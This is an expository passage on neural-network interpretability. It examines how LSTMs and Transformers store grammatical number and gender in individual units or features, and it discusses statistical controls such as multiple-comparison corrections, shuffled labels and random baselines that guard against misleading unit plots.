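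Sukumaran and colleagues ran a similar search in French. They trained eight LSTMs with 1,300 units each on Wikipedia, five of the ordinary kind and three in which the input and output word vectors share their weights. They then silenced every unit in turn. In some sentences with a second noun of the other gender, losing one unit cost more than 40% of accuracy. They describe one model in detail:

| Unit | Silencing it hurts agreement with | Proposed role |
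|---|---|---|
| 1098 | singular and plural nouns | stores gender |
| 870 | plural nouns | stores the gender of plural nouns |
| 958 | nouns far from the agreeing word or followed by an attractor | follows sentence structure |

The plots show the input gate, forget gate, cell state and hidden state, with curves split by the subject's number and gender. Units 1098 and 870 become active at the subject and carry its gender to the adjective or participle, often through a steady cell state. The same units matter for both adjectives ("bleue") and participles ("tombée"), which is evidence that they store gender in general rather than a preference for particular words.

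Sukumaran and colleagues also used t-SNE, which places similar items close together, to plot each unit's whole time course as a point on a map. The points for units 1098 and 870 formed clear clusters by gender. As expected, the points for unit 958 and an arbitrary unit, 624, were less separated, though one arbitrary unit is a small control group.

Silencing unit 958 alone does real harm in long sentences, whereas silencing its English counterpart, unit 1150, did no comparable damage. The evidence for unit 1150's role is therefore mainly its curve and its connections. However, there is less evidence that unit 958 represents sentence depth, because the French sentences do not separate depth from word position as the English ones did.

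It is odd that a unit should matter for the gender of plural nouns only. The unit might store gender after every noun, while its output weights separate only the plural adjectives "bleus" and "bleues", not the singular "bleu" and "bleue". Alternatively, the singular articles "le" and "la" may give the model a second source of gender, so it doesn't need the unit for singular nouns. Plotting the unit's cell state after singular nouns and examining its output weights could show which explanation is right.

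Among the other French models, three have one critical unit for the gender of singular nouns and another for the gender of plural nouns, while three have a single gender unit for both. As with one-sided and two-sided number units, models trained on the same text reach the same general solution but differ in the details.

The study is a conference paper with two pages of text, and its counts of critical units vary. The abstract reports one to five per model, the results section two or three, and the table of units one to three. The threshold probably explains much of this variation. The plots mark every unit whose silencing lowers accuracy to more than three standard deviations below the average for all units. If the scores of 1,300 units followed a bell curve, nearly two would pass that threshold by chance in each test, on average. Units 870, 958 and 1098 recur in many conditions, so chance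 cannot explain them, but a unit that appears once, such as 1202, may well be noise.

In all these tests, silencing gender units disrupted agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as support for the idea that masculine is the default and feminine is the value the model has to store.

### Does the model store only one of the two values?

The idea comes from Jumelet and colleagues, who analysed the English model's constants and found evidence that it defaults to singular. A model with this default needs to remember only plurals, because forgetting a singular does no harm.

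The strict version of this account cannot be right for the model they studied, because unit 988 stores singular number and the model needs that unit when the attractor is plural. It is more plausible that a weaker version holds, where the model stores both numbers but favours the singular when the evidence is weak.

The size of that lean also depends on the method of calculation. After peer review, Jumelet and colleagues found that their original way of splitting up the gate functions attributed too much to the constants, so they corrected it and published both sets of results. The table shows accuracy on NounPP sentences with two singular nouns.

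| What counts towards the prediction | Original calculation | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the constants | 100% | 99.8% |
| The subject, without its interactions with the constants | 14.8% | 72.7% |

The constants favour the singular in both calculations. The first makes the model appear to depend on them entirely, but the second suggests that the word "boy" alone provides considerable evidence for the singular.

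The Italian runs also support a singular default. In all 20 models, accuracy was higher in SP than in PS, both before and after the ablations. As the researchers silenced more units, accuracy in PS fell below chance, so the models were choosing the singular in most of those sentences. However, the last noun in a PS sentence is singular, so transient units would push the model towards the singular even without a default. The evidence for a default therefore comes from the comparison with SP, where the same interference pushes towards the plural and a default would counteract it.

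The intact English model shows the opposite order, probably because its output layer favours plural verb forms, which are more frequent in English because they double as infinitives. Italian plural verbs do not. The LSTM layers may therefore default to the singular in both languages, with the output layer partly masking this default in English.

Sentences in which both nouns have the same number provide a cleaner test, because the attractor cannot favor the wrong verb form. Silencing the English plural unit lowered accuracy by about 21 points when both nouns were plural (PP), while silencing the singular unit lowered it by less than ten when both were singular (SS), as expected if the model defaults to singular. With three adverbial words and no second noun, however, the losses were similar, at 20 points for plural subjects and 17 for singular ones, so the evidence for a singular default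 is mixed.

For gender, the studies disagree:

| Models | Agreement tested | Apparent default |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | verb and subject, number | singular |
| 20 Italian LSTMs | verb and subject, number | singular |
| English LSTM | "he" or "she" | masculine |
| 8 French LSTMs | adjective or participle and noun, gender | masculine |
| 20 Italian LSTMs | adjective and noun, gender | none |

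The English result concerns pronouns for people rather than grammatical gender, as in "robe". Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", with 500 for each combination of male and female nouns. In a second set, they replaced the nouns with stereotypically male or female jobs, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows how often the model gave "he" a higher probability than "she".

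| Subject and object | Nouns with a definite gender | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Both male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Both female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

Two definitely female nouns are enough to make the model choose "she", but two nouns for stereotypically female jobs are not. The model's constants explain this bias towards "he". In the output layer, the constant is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" by 5.3 whatever the input. The constants in the gates also favour "he".

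Frequency alone does not determine which value becomes the default. The default is the more common value for pronouns ("he" occurs nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text) but the rarer one for verbs.

The contrast between French and Italian is harder to explain, because the two languages have similar gender systems. The Italian averages of 56% and 52% lean slightly towards the masculine, but a real default would have pushed one condition well above chance and the other below it. The tests also used different nouns, for people in Italian and for things such as dresses and bags in French. The ablations differ too, as the French results come from silencing one unit at a time. Sukumaran and colleagues mention that the masculine may be "redundantly or diffusely encoded", which would also protect it from the loss of one unit.

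Running the Italian top-k procedure on the French models, silencing more and more units, would show whether masculine is the default or is just encoded across more units. If it is the default, agreement with masculine nouns should stay correct even after every gender unit is silenced. If it is encoded across more units, that agreement should eventually fail too.

### Changing a translation

A more demanding test than silencing a unit is to set it to the value for the other number or gender and see whether the output changes to match. Bau and colleagues tried this with an LSTM that translates English into Spanish. They looked for units in the part of the network that reads the English sentence, choosing those whose values best predicted the number, gender or tense of the matching Spanish word. They then ran the encoder as usual, replaced those units' values at the English word, and let the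 model produce its translation. The replacement value was

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average for the original property, μ₂ its average for the desired one, and β an adjustable strength. If a unit averages −0.2 for masculine and 0.3 for feminine, β = −1 gives 0.3, the feminine average, and β = −2 gives 0.8, well past it.

A change counted as a success if the Spanish word that matched the English one then had the desired property.

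| Change | Units altered | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing one unit was enough to control tense in most cases in one direction, but even changing five usually failed to control number or gender, and changing more did not help. Single examples can look more impressive than these rates. For "The interested parties", raising one number unit from 0 to 0.125 changed the translation from the plural "Las partes interesadas" to the singular "La parte interesada". Raising it to 0.5 produced "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense.

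Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more units than tense. But Spanish grammar also makes gender harder to change than tense. A verb has both past and present forms, while most nouns have only one gender, so changing it means finding another noun. In one success, "Cuestiones relativas a la información" became "Temas relativos a la información", because Spanish has a masculine noun close in meaning to "cuestiones". In another, the feminine "partes" became "partidos", which usually means political parties or sports matches. Where no suitable synonym exists, even perfect control of the gender units could not produce a good translation. The 21% success rate is therefore weak evidence that gender is widely distributed.

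The translation model's design may also limit the effect. Its decoder can use the encoder's states at other words through attention, so the states at "interested" or the article may still encode the old number after the researchers have changed the state at "parties". The language model with units 776 and 988 has no attention mechanism for accessing its earlier states.

A model seems more likely to develop a clear unit for a feature when its choice of output words depends on that feature. Bau and colleagues took a tense unit from an English-Arabic model and found its best match in each of their other models. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.57 in the other two Arabic models. Ignoring sign, they ranged from 0.18 to 0.51 in the Chinese models and from 0.03 to 0.33 in models that merely copied the English. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, and a copying model can reproduce "supported" without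 representing it as past tense.

### Number in Transformers

A Transformer can attend directly to the subject, so it does not have to hold the subject's number while it reads the words that follow. Anyone searching for a cell that stays high from "boys" to "greet" would therefore start from the wrong assumption about how the model works.

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced how number reaches the verb in Pythia-70m, a six-layer Transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders to extract readable features and looked for features whose values differed between singular and plural subjects. They then changed those values and measured the effect on several hundred verbs.

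In sentences such as "The men in the park", the model marks plural at "men". Attention copies the number directly to the last word before the verb, where another feature promotes plural verbs. A second route copies the number first to the word right after the subject and then to that last word. The researchers found no important route with more than two such steps, even in sentences of 11 words.

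One Transformer feature in the fourth layer above the first, labeled 4:attn:429, is present at every later word in the clause that follows a plural subject. Plotted across the sentence, it would look just like a persistent LSTM unit. But attention copies the value afresh at each word, whereas an LSTM cell passes on what it already holds. One can tell them apart by changing the value at a word in the middle. In an LSTM, the change carries over to the next word, while in the Transformer, attention can retrieve the grammatical number again at the next word.

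The feature interferes with agreement much as a persistent unit in an LSTM does. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb must be singular, but the plural copied from "boys" favors a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at the last word, the preference for singular verbs rose and much of the interference disappeared. This is direct evidence that, in a Transformer, the stored number of the outer subject disrupts agreement with the inner subject.

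### A plural mark and no singular mark

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find features for both singular and plural nouns, but in Pythia they found only plural ones, except in their longest sentences. They then searched the word vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, and found just one feature that was higher for singulars. In Pythia, one output feature favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing that feature. Jumelet and colleagues proposed a similar account for LSTMs.

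If the singular is the default, removing the plural mark should make the model treat a plural subject as singular. The table shows how far changing the strongest plural feature shifted the model's verb preference in sentences with a prepositional phrase. A shift of 100% would take it all the way to the preference for the other number.

| Model | Plural mark removed from a plural noun | Plural mark added to a singular noun |
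|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 33% | 67% |

All the models mark plurals. Removing the mark works better in the first two, but adding it works better in Llama.

The method could also produce part of the asymmetry. Sparse autoencoders seldom use negative feature values, and they include a constant vector. Suppose a model encodes singular as −1 and plural as 1 along one direction. If the constant vector lies at −1 along that direction, the autoencoder needs a feature of strength 2 for plurals and none for singulars, even though the model encodes both. The changes in verb choice are therefore better evidence for a default than the list of features.

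The features also divide plural nouns by meaning. In Pythia, one responds mostly to words for people, such as "farmers" and "voters", another mostly to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to words for art, religion and communication. The two larger models each have one dominant plural feature instead.

### Agreement units in larger models

Other researchers have searched Transformers for single units without translating them into features. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* covers seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the researchers used 500 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences to select the 1% of units that responded most differently to the two versions. They then silenced these units and tested the model on 500 new pairs.

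Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. That average covers all 67 phenomena, most of which have nothing to do with agreement. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma, so the selected units are important in some of these models and nearly irrelevant in others.

There are also far more of them than there are number units in an LSTM. In these models, 1% comes to between about 675 and 1,310 units, and the larger figure exceeds the total number of units in the English LSTM. Two of the LSTM's units were enough to bring agreement accuracy with an attractor down to chance. This difference does not prove that number is more widely spread in Transformers, because the researchers fixed the percentage in advance instead of looking for the smallest sufficient group.

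Their way of choosing units would in any case miss a unit like 988. In a pair like "the boy near the cars greets" and "the boy near the cars greet", a persistent unit has the same value in both sentences until the verb. The method compares the values at the last word, so it tends to select units that react to the verb or to the error. Most of the units for subject-verb agreement lie in the final layers, close to the output, which fits this explanation.

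The most interesting result is that different kinds of agreement share some units. On average, 23% of the units selected for subject-verb agreement were also selected for other kinds, such as determiner-noun agreement ("this book" against "these book"). Only 7% were also selected for phenomena that do not involve agreement. Some of the shared units may respond to meaning, however. When the researchers replaced nouns or verbs without breaking any grammatical rule, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

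Some units also handle agreement in more than one language. In Gemma, the agreement units for English overlapped by about 10% with those for Russian and 2% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with similar grammar tended to share more units (correlation 0.46). There is no equivalent result for LSTMs, because the English, Italian and French models each learned a single language.

Another question about gender in Transformers is whether shared units reflect a rule or just shared words. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the German articles, whose form depends on both gender and case. "Der" is masculine when the noun is the subject, but feminine in the dative and genitive. For one combination of gender and case at a time, they learned how to alter the weights of six models so that each would swap one article for another. These alterations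 often affected other combinations too, and the most affected neurons overlapped substantially.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than a strict rule. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a model that had correctly identified gender and case would still have to produce "der" in three different cells of the table, and could use the same neurons for that last step. Testing the rule itself would require changing the stored gender and checking whether articles, adjectives and pronouns all change to match.

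Newer recurrent models are a more natural place to look for persistent units. At every word, Mamba multiplies each stored value by a number between 0 and 1, much like a forget gate, so one can plot the stored values and apply the attractor test directly. But Mamba computes that number from the layer's input, without using the stored values. A unit like 1150, which controls number units in its own layer of the English LSTM, could therefore control only those in higher layers of Mamba. Some xLSTM layers store a matrix instead of a single value per unit, so a decoder would be a better starting point there than plotting each entry.

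## How a convincing plot can mislead

A unit's curves can separate at "boys" and "boy", stay apart past the attractor, and still play no part in agreement. The gap may be due to chance, or the model may store number in that unit without using it. Plots can also hide a feature that the model does track, because the model may spread it over so many units that no single unit's plot shows it.

### The best of 1,300 units

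Among 1,300 units, some will pass almost any test by chance. The table shows how many would pass on average if no unit tracked number and the scores followed a bell curve.

| Test | Chance that one unit passes | Expected number among 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% significance | 5% | 65 |
| 1% significance | 1% | 13 |
| Three standard deviations, either side | 0.27% | 3.5 |
| Three standard deviations, one side | 0.135% | 1.8 |
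| Four standard deviations, one side | 0.003% | 0.04 |

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues picked as syntax units those whose weights in the regression on depth were more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the weights had followed a bell curve, three or four units would have passed this cut-off whatever the regression predicted. This may be one reason why most of the group had no readable pattern. They also had evidence beyond the cut-off, from comparing the group with random groups of the same size.

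In a famous case of this error from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error with BERT, a Transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. The model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing, but some of its internal values still correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether a film review was favourable.

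Chance alone can also produce a large gap between the singular and plural curves. Suppose that each of 20 singular and 20 plural nouns gives a unit a random value with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32. Among 1,300 such units, the largest gap will be around 3.3 standard errors, or about 1.0, so that unit's curves will be about one standard deviation apart even though it carries no information about number. Running 600 sentences with the same nouns hardly helps, because each noun's random value is repeated in every sentence that uses it.

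A gap between the curves can last for several words and still be due to chance. An LSTM cell can carry most of its old value to the next word, so a chance gap at the subject may persist until the verb. In that case, a gap across five words is no more evidence than a gap at one. Testing the unit on new nouns shows whether the gap is real, since only a chance gap will shrink to around zero.

The simplest correction for the number of tests, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 1,300, which gives 0.0038% or just under four standard deviations. This is strict, and it may reject real but weaker units. A milder rule by Benjamini and Hochberg sorts the units by their p-values (the probability of a score at least that high by chance). It accepts the first k units, where k is the largest number for which

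p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 1,300

For twelve units to be accepted, the twelfth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00046. If the units are roughly independent, on average at most about 5% of the accepted units will be false positives.

Shuffling the labels, as in the candidate search, avoids the assumption of a bell curve and gives a p-value for the best unit:

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

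If two of 100 shuffles produce a best score that high, p is 3/101, or 0.03. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, however few shuffles there are. It also means that the lowest possible p with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or 0.048, just low enough for a 5% test.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* gives an example of such a control. The researchers selected the top 1% of units separately on two halves of the sentence pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. Between 63% and 95% of the units selected on one half were also selected on the other. They then took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the selection. The overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% expected from two random selections of that size. The real overlap therefore can't come from units that have extreme values on any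 text.

### Rising curves and word position

A unit can pass every test for luck and still get the wrong label. Many of the units that Bau and colleagues found in several translation models track a word's position in the sentence. For each unit, they calculated how much of its variation position accounts for:

share = 1 − (average variance among words at the same position) / (total variance)

If a unit's total variance is 0.25 and its variance at a fixed position averages 0.02, position accounts for 92% of the variance. In an English-Spanish model, position did account for 92% in the top unit, and for 88% in another. It accounted for more than 60% in eight of the ten units ranked highest by minimum correlation. Other units depended on the word itself. For unit 260, the current word accounted for 94% of the variance and position for less than 1%.

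In the NounPP pattern, such a position unit would rise steadily from "boy" to "greets", just as a unit that tracks an open subject-verb dependency might. It could not be mistaken for a number unit there, because all four conditions have the same number of words. In corpus sentences it could be, since sentences with plural subjects may be longer or put the subject later.

Unit 1150, the syntax unit, passes the main check for position. Its value drops right after the verb, which is the fifth word in "the boy most probably greets the guy", the sixth in "the boy near the car greets the guy" and the seventh in "the boy that watches the dog greets the guy". A unit that only counted words would not be expected to drop at three different positions. But position may still explain part of the curve. The value rises from word to word before the drop, which a marker for an open dependency doesn't need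 to do, so the unit may also count the words since the subject.

Adding "today" at the start of each sentence would help distinguish these possibilities. If the unit counts from the subject, the whole curve should move one word to the right and keep its height. If it counts from the start of the sentence, its value at "boy" should go up.

### Different meanings in different texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched several text collections for the sentences that produced the highest values in one unit, number 221 in BERT's last layer. On the question website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date, such as "On 20 August 2010". In novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Someone who looked at only one of these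 collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the unit does.

Unit 221 was not exceptional. The researchers drew sets of ten sentences from four collections, and two people judged each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for a unit, others contained those with the highest values for a random direction (a weighted sum of all the units, with random weights), and the rest contained random sentences.

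| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for one unit | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The random directions have no special role in the model, yet they looked just as meaningful as the units. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar values, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the extreme sentences differ from one collection to the next. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

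Some patterns hold more widely. For 27.0% of word-unit pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's value rose. The same was true of 22.7% of pairs in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both.

Template sentences are a narrow collection too. NounPP has 20 nouns for people and 10 for places, always in the same order. The two-by-two design gives some protection because it compares whole conditions that differ only in number, but it doesn't show what else the unit responds to. A unit might track the plural in every NounPP sentence and still react mostly to dates or lists in Wikipedia.

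As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more than one data set. For a number unit, one could colour a few pages each of encyclopedia text, fiction and dialogue by the unit's values. Random directions are also a useful comparison here. If people find equally good patterns in them, the pattern isn't evidence about the unit.

### Selective units that do not matter

A unit can respond clearly to one feature in every text and still contribute little to the model's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in image classifiers were also the most important. For each unit, they calculated

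selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of images it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

They then silenced each unit and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from silencing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

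According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another group later confirmed this result when silencing one unit at a time but found selectivity beneficial when silencing many together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the benefit mild and attributes the conflict to redundancy, since several units may do the same job. It also describes experiments in which networks performed well with less selective units, and sometimes better.

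Morcos and colleagues measured damage by the network's error on all images, which may also understate what selective units do. If a unit matters only for cats and a tenth of the images show cats, silencing it can cause errors on at most that tenth. Easy corpus sentences can dilute the effect of unit 988 in the same way.

Their formula does not suit LSTM units in any case, because it requires activity that is never negative. For a unit that averages −0.8 after singular subjects and 0.8 after plural ones, the denominator is zero. The AUC also works with negative values.

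The general warning still applies to language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon's units recurred across the two halves of the data and how much accuracy fell without them. Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings of units and found that the best units for decoding number were not always the ones that changed the output most. A clean gap between two curves is a reason to test a unit's effect, but the plot alone doesn't show that the unit has one.

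### Features that no single plot shows

Suppose that number shifts each of 400 cells by only 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise in each cell. For a single cell, the AUC is 0.56, barely above chance, and the bands for singular and plural overlap almost completely. Summing all 400 cells gives a total shift of 80 and noise of √400 = 20, so the two groups are four standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.998. Someone who looked at all 400 plots would conclude that the model doesn't store number, although the cells together encode it almost perfectly.

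Hupkes and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a network of just 15 units, a GRU that read arithmetic such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and had to give the answer. When they plotted every unit, two changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but the output weights showed that one of the two hardly affected the answer. Another unit might have marked how far a minus sign applied. The plots gave them ideas about what to look at next but did not show how the network did the calculation.

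The researchers then wrote down two methods that the network might be using. In the recursive method, it would work out each bracket separately and store the results. In the cumulative method, it would keep a running total and add or subtract each number as it arrived. The two methods require different stored values. After "three" in

( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )

the recursive method holds −1, the value of the inner bracket so far, while the cumulative method holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. For each method, they trained a linear classifier, which they call a diagnostic classifier, to predict these values from all 15 units together.

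Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the cumulative method fitted much better than the recursive one, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and expected values compared with 0.52. A classifier could also tell from the units whether the network was adding or subtracting, with 98% to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine. The fit was poor for expressions with most of their brackets on the right, so the network only approximated the cumulative method.

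The classifiers improved on the plots because they tested a complete account of the calculation and measured how well it fitted. But like every decoder, they show what information the units contain, but not whether the network uses it.

Single units still deserve more attention in an LSTM than in most networks, because each cell has its own forget gate. Take two made-up cells that mix number and tense:

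| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, past | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Plural, present | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The sum of the two cells encodes number, and their difference encodes tense. Suppose the model needs to forget tense but keep number. Sentences that differ only in tense would then have to end up with the same cell values. The only fixed pair of forget gates that does this is 0 and 0, which erases number too. If cell 1 stored only number and cell 2 only tense, gates of 1 and 0 would keep number and erase tense in every sentence.

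The gates therefore make it easier to use separate cells for features that the model has to keep for different lengths of time. But the network could instead set the gates differently for each tense or write a correction into the cells. One cell can also hold several features, and several cells can hold the same one. In the 20 Italian models, silencing fewer than four units brought agreement to chance, which is good evidence that training often produces separate cells for number.

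A random rotation would test the argument directly. The experimenter replaces the 650 cell values of a layer with 650 different mixtures of them, chosen so that no information is lost, and repeats the search for number units on the mixtures. A signal that was in one cell is now spread across the mixtures, each of which receives on average 1/650 of its squared size. The original units are a natural way to divide up the memory if they separate singular from plural much better than the best mixtures do, but not if the mixtures do just as well, as they did in the experiment with BERT.

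### Untrained networks and random units

It is tempting to compare a decoder with guessing, but a network with random weights can do much better than that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests of this, two with BERT and one with the Transformer Pythia-160m. In each, the researchers trained classifiers on the network's layers and repeated the analysis on 100 randomised versions of the network:

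| What the classifier had to predict | Layers better than simple guessing | Layers better than the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | all | none |
| Part of speech | all | middle layers only |
| Location of a place from its name | all | final layers |

The randomised networks do well because the input already contains much of the answer. Even random layers preserve some information about which words were in the input, and a classifier can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. For the locations, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the learned word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained 38%. For the film reviews, this means that the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that training taught BERT anything about sentiment, though BERT may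 still use it.

Two versions of this control are useful for an LSTM. In the first, all the weights are random, including the word vectors. The vectors for "boys" and "parents" then have nothing in common, so any gap between singular and plural is due to chance in which nouns were used, and the highest score shows how well a unit can score by chance. In the second, the word vectors come from the trained model and only the LSTM layers are random. If the word vectors encode number consistently, many random units will separate singular from plural at the subject.

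These units will probably not hold the number until the verb. If the random weights are close to zero, each forget gate is close to 0.5, so only about 12.5% of the stored value is left three words later. The attractor also enters through an input gate that is half open. An LSTM can therefore show a gap at "boys" with almost no training, and only the part of the curve after the attractor is strong evidence of learning.

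Ablations need a random comparison as well. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small 12-layer Transformers on English and one of 15 other languages. They then silenced the 5% of units that responded most strongly to grammatical English sentences compared with ungrammatical ones. When they did this to the hidden states that each layer passes on, accuracy fell, but silencing random hidden states lowered it by practically the same amount. Without the random comparison, the selected units would have looked essential for grammar.

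Silencing the selected units inside the layers, in the attention and feed-forward parts together, had a larger effect. It reduced accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. Silencing units in the hidden states also had a larger effect when a translation of the sentence came first, reducing accuracy by nearly 5%. Issam and colleagues suggest that later layers can usually compensate for the silenced units, but that the translation moves the relevant units to the last layers, where no later layer can compensate.

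The finding seems to contradict *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where silencing the selected 1% of hidden states did over four times as much harm as silencing random ones. The share of units silenced does not fully explain the disagreement, because silencing selected units in that study also did more harm than silencing random ones at 5%, the share Issam and colleagues used. The much larger models in that study may be part of the reason.

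Issam and colleagues counted how many of the selected units two models had in common, and took more shared units as a sign that the models process English grammar in similar ways. But models with the same random starting weights may share units for reasons unrelated to language, so the researchers also ran the selection on untrained networks with the same starting weights and corrected for the overlap they found there.

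### How units 776 and 988 fare

The plural and singular units of the English model have passed more of these checks than most published units, though not all of them.

| Check | Unit 776 (plural) | Unit 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between conditions with equal word positions | passes | passes |
| Output weights favour the matching verb form | passes | passes |
| Silencing does far more harm than for ordinary units | passes | passes |
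| A gradient-based method finds the same unit | passes | passes |
| Large loss on corpus sentences | passes | fails |
| Matters for only one number | ablation yes, gradients no | ablation yes, gradients no |
| Shuffled labels | not reported | not reported |
| Untrained network | not reported | not reported |
| Random directions | not reported | not reported |

It is implausible that units 776 and 988 stood out by chance. Some unit always ranks first, so ranking first is not evidence by itself, but these effects are large. Silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy by 44 points in the PS condition of NounPP, and silencing unit 988 lowered it by 33 points in SP. With 600 independent sentences, the standard error of an accuracy score would be at most 2 points. The sentences share nouns, so the true error is larger, but the same two units also stand out in the output weights, which do not depend on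 the test sentences.

The scan of all 1,300 units also serves as a more complete random baseline than most studies have, because the researchers silenced each of the other units in the same way and on the same sentences.

The clearest failure is unit 988, because silencing it had no large effect on the corpus set. Easy sentences may have diluted the effect, or the unit might matter less in natural text than in the template. Scoring only the corpus sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor would distinguish these explanations.

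The names "plural unit" and "singular unit" are also only partly supported, because Lu and colleagues found, using gradients, that both units had high influence for both numbers.

The paper reports no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network, but this matters less for the ablation scan than for the curves and the decoder that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues applied across the sentence. The scan compares the model's choice with the correct verb and doesn't measure a difference between labels, so shuffling them would add little. An untrained network can't make verbs agree with their subjects, so ablating its units couldn't impair agreement.

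A comparison with random directions would be more interesting, because it would show whether number is stored specifically in these two cells or whether many mixtures of cells would look as good. The ablations already favour the first explanation, since removing one of these cells brings agreement close to chance, while removing one random direction out of 650 would normally take away only a tiny part of any stored signal.

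A footnote in the paper says that the key findings recurred in training runs with different starting weights and settings, but it gives no figures. Such figures are available for the Italian models.

None of these checks guarantees that only one explanation fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Silencing either unit leaves the output unchanged, so the other seems to produce it alone. Forcing either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units contribute.

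The corresponding test for the two number units is to run the model on "the boy near the car" and then give both units the values they have after "the boys near the car". If the model now assigns "greet" a higher probability than "greets", the two units are enough to determine the verb form. If "greets" is still more probable, the two units are necessary in difficult sentences, but other units also affect the verb form. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues only set units to zero, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities.
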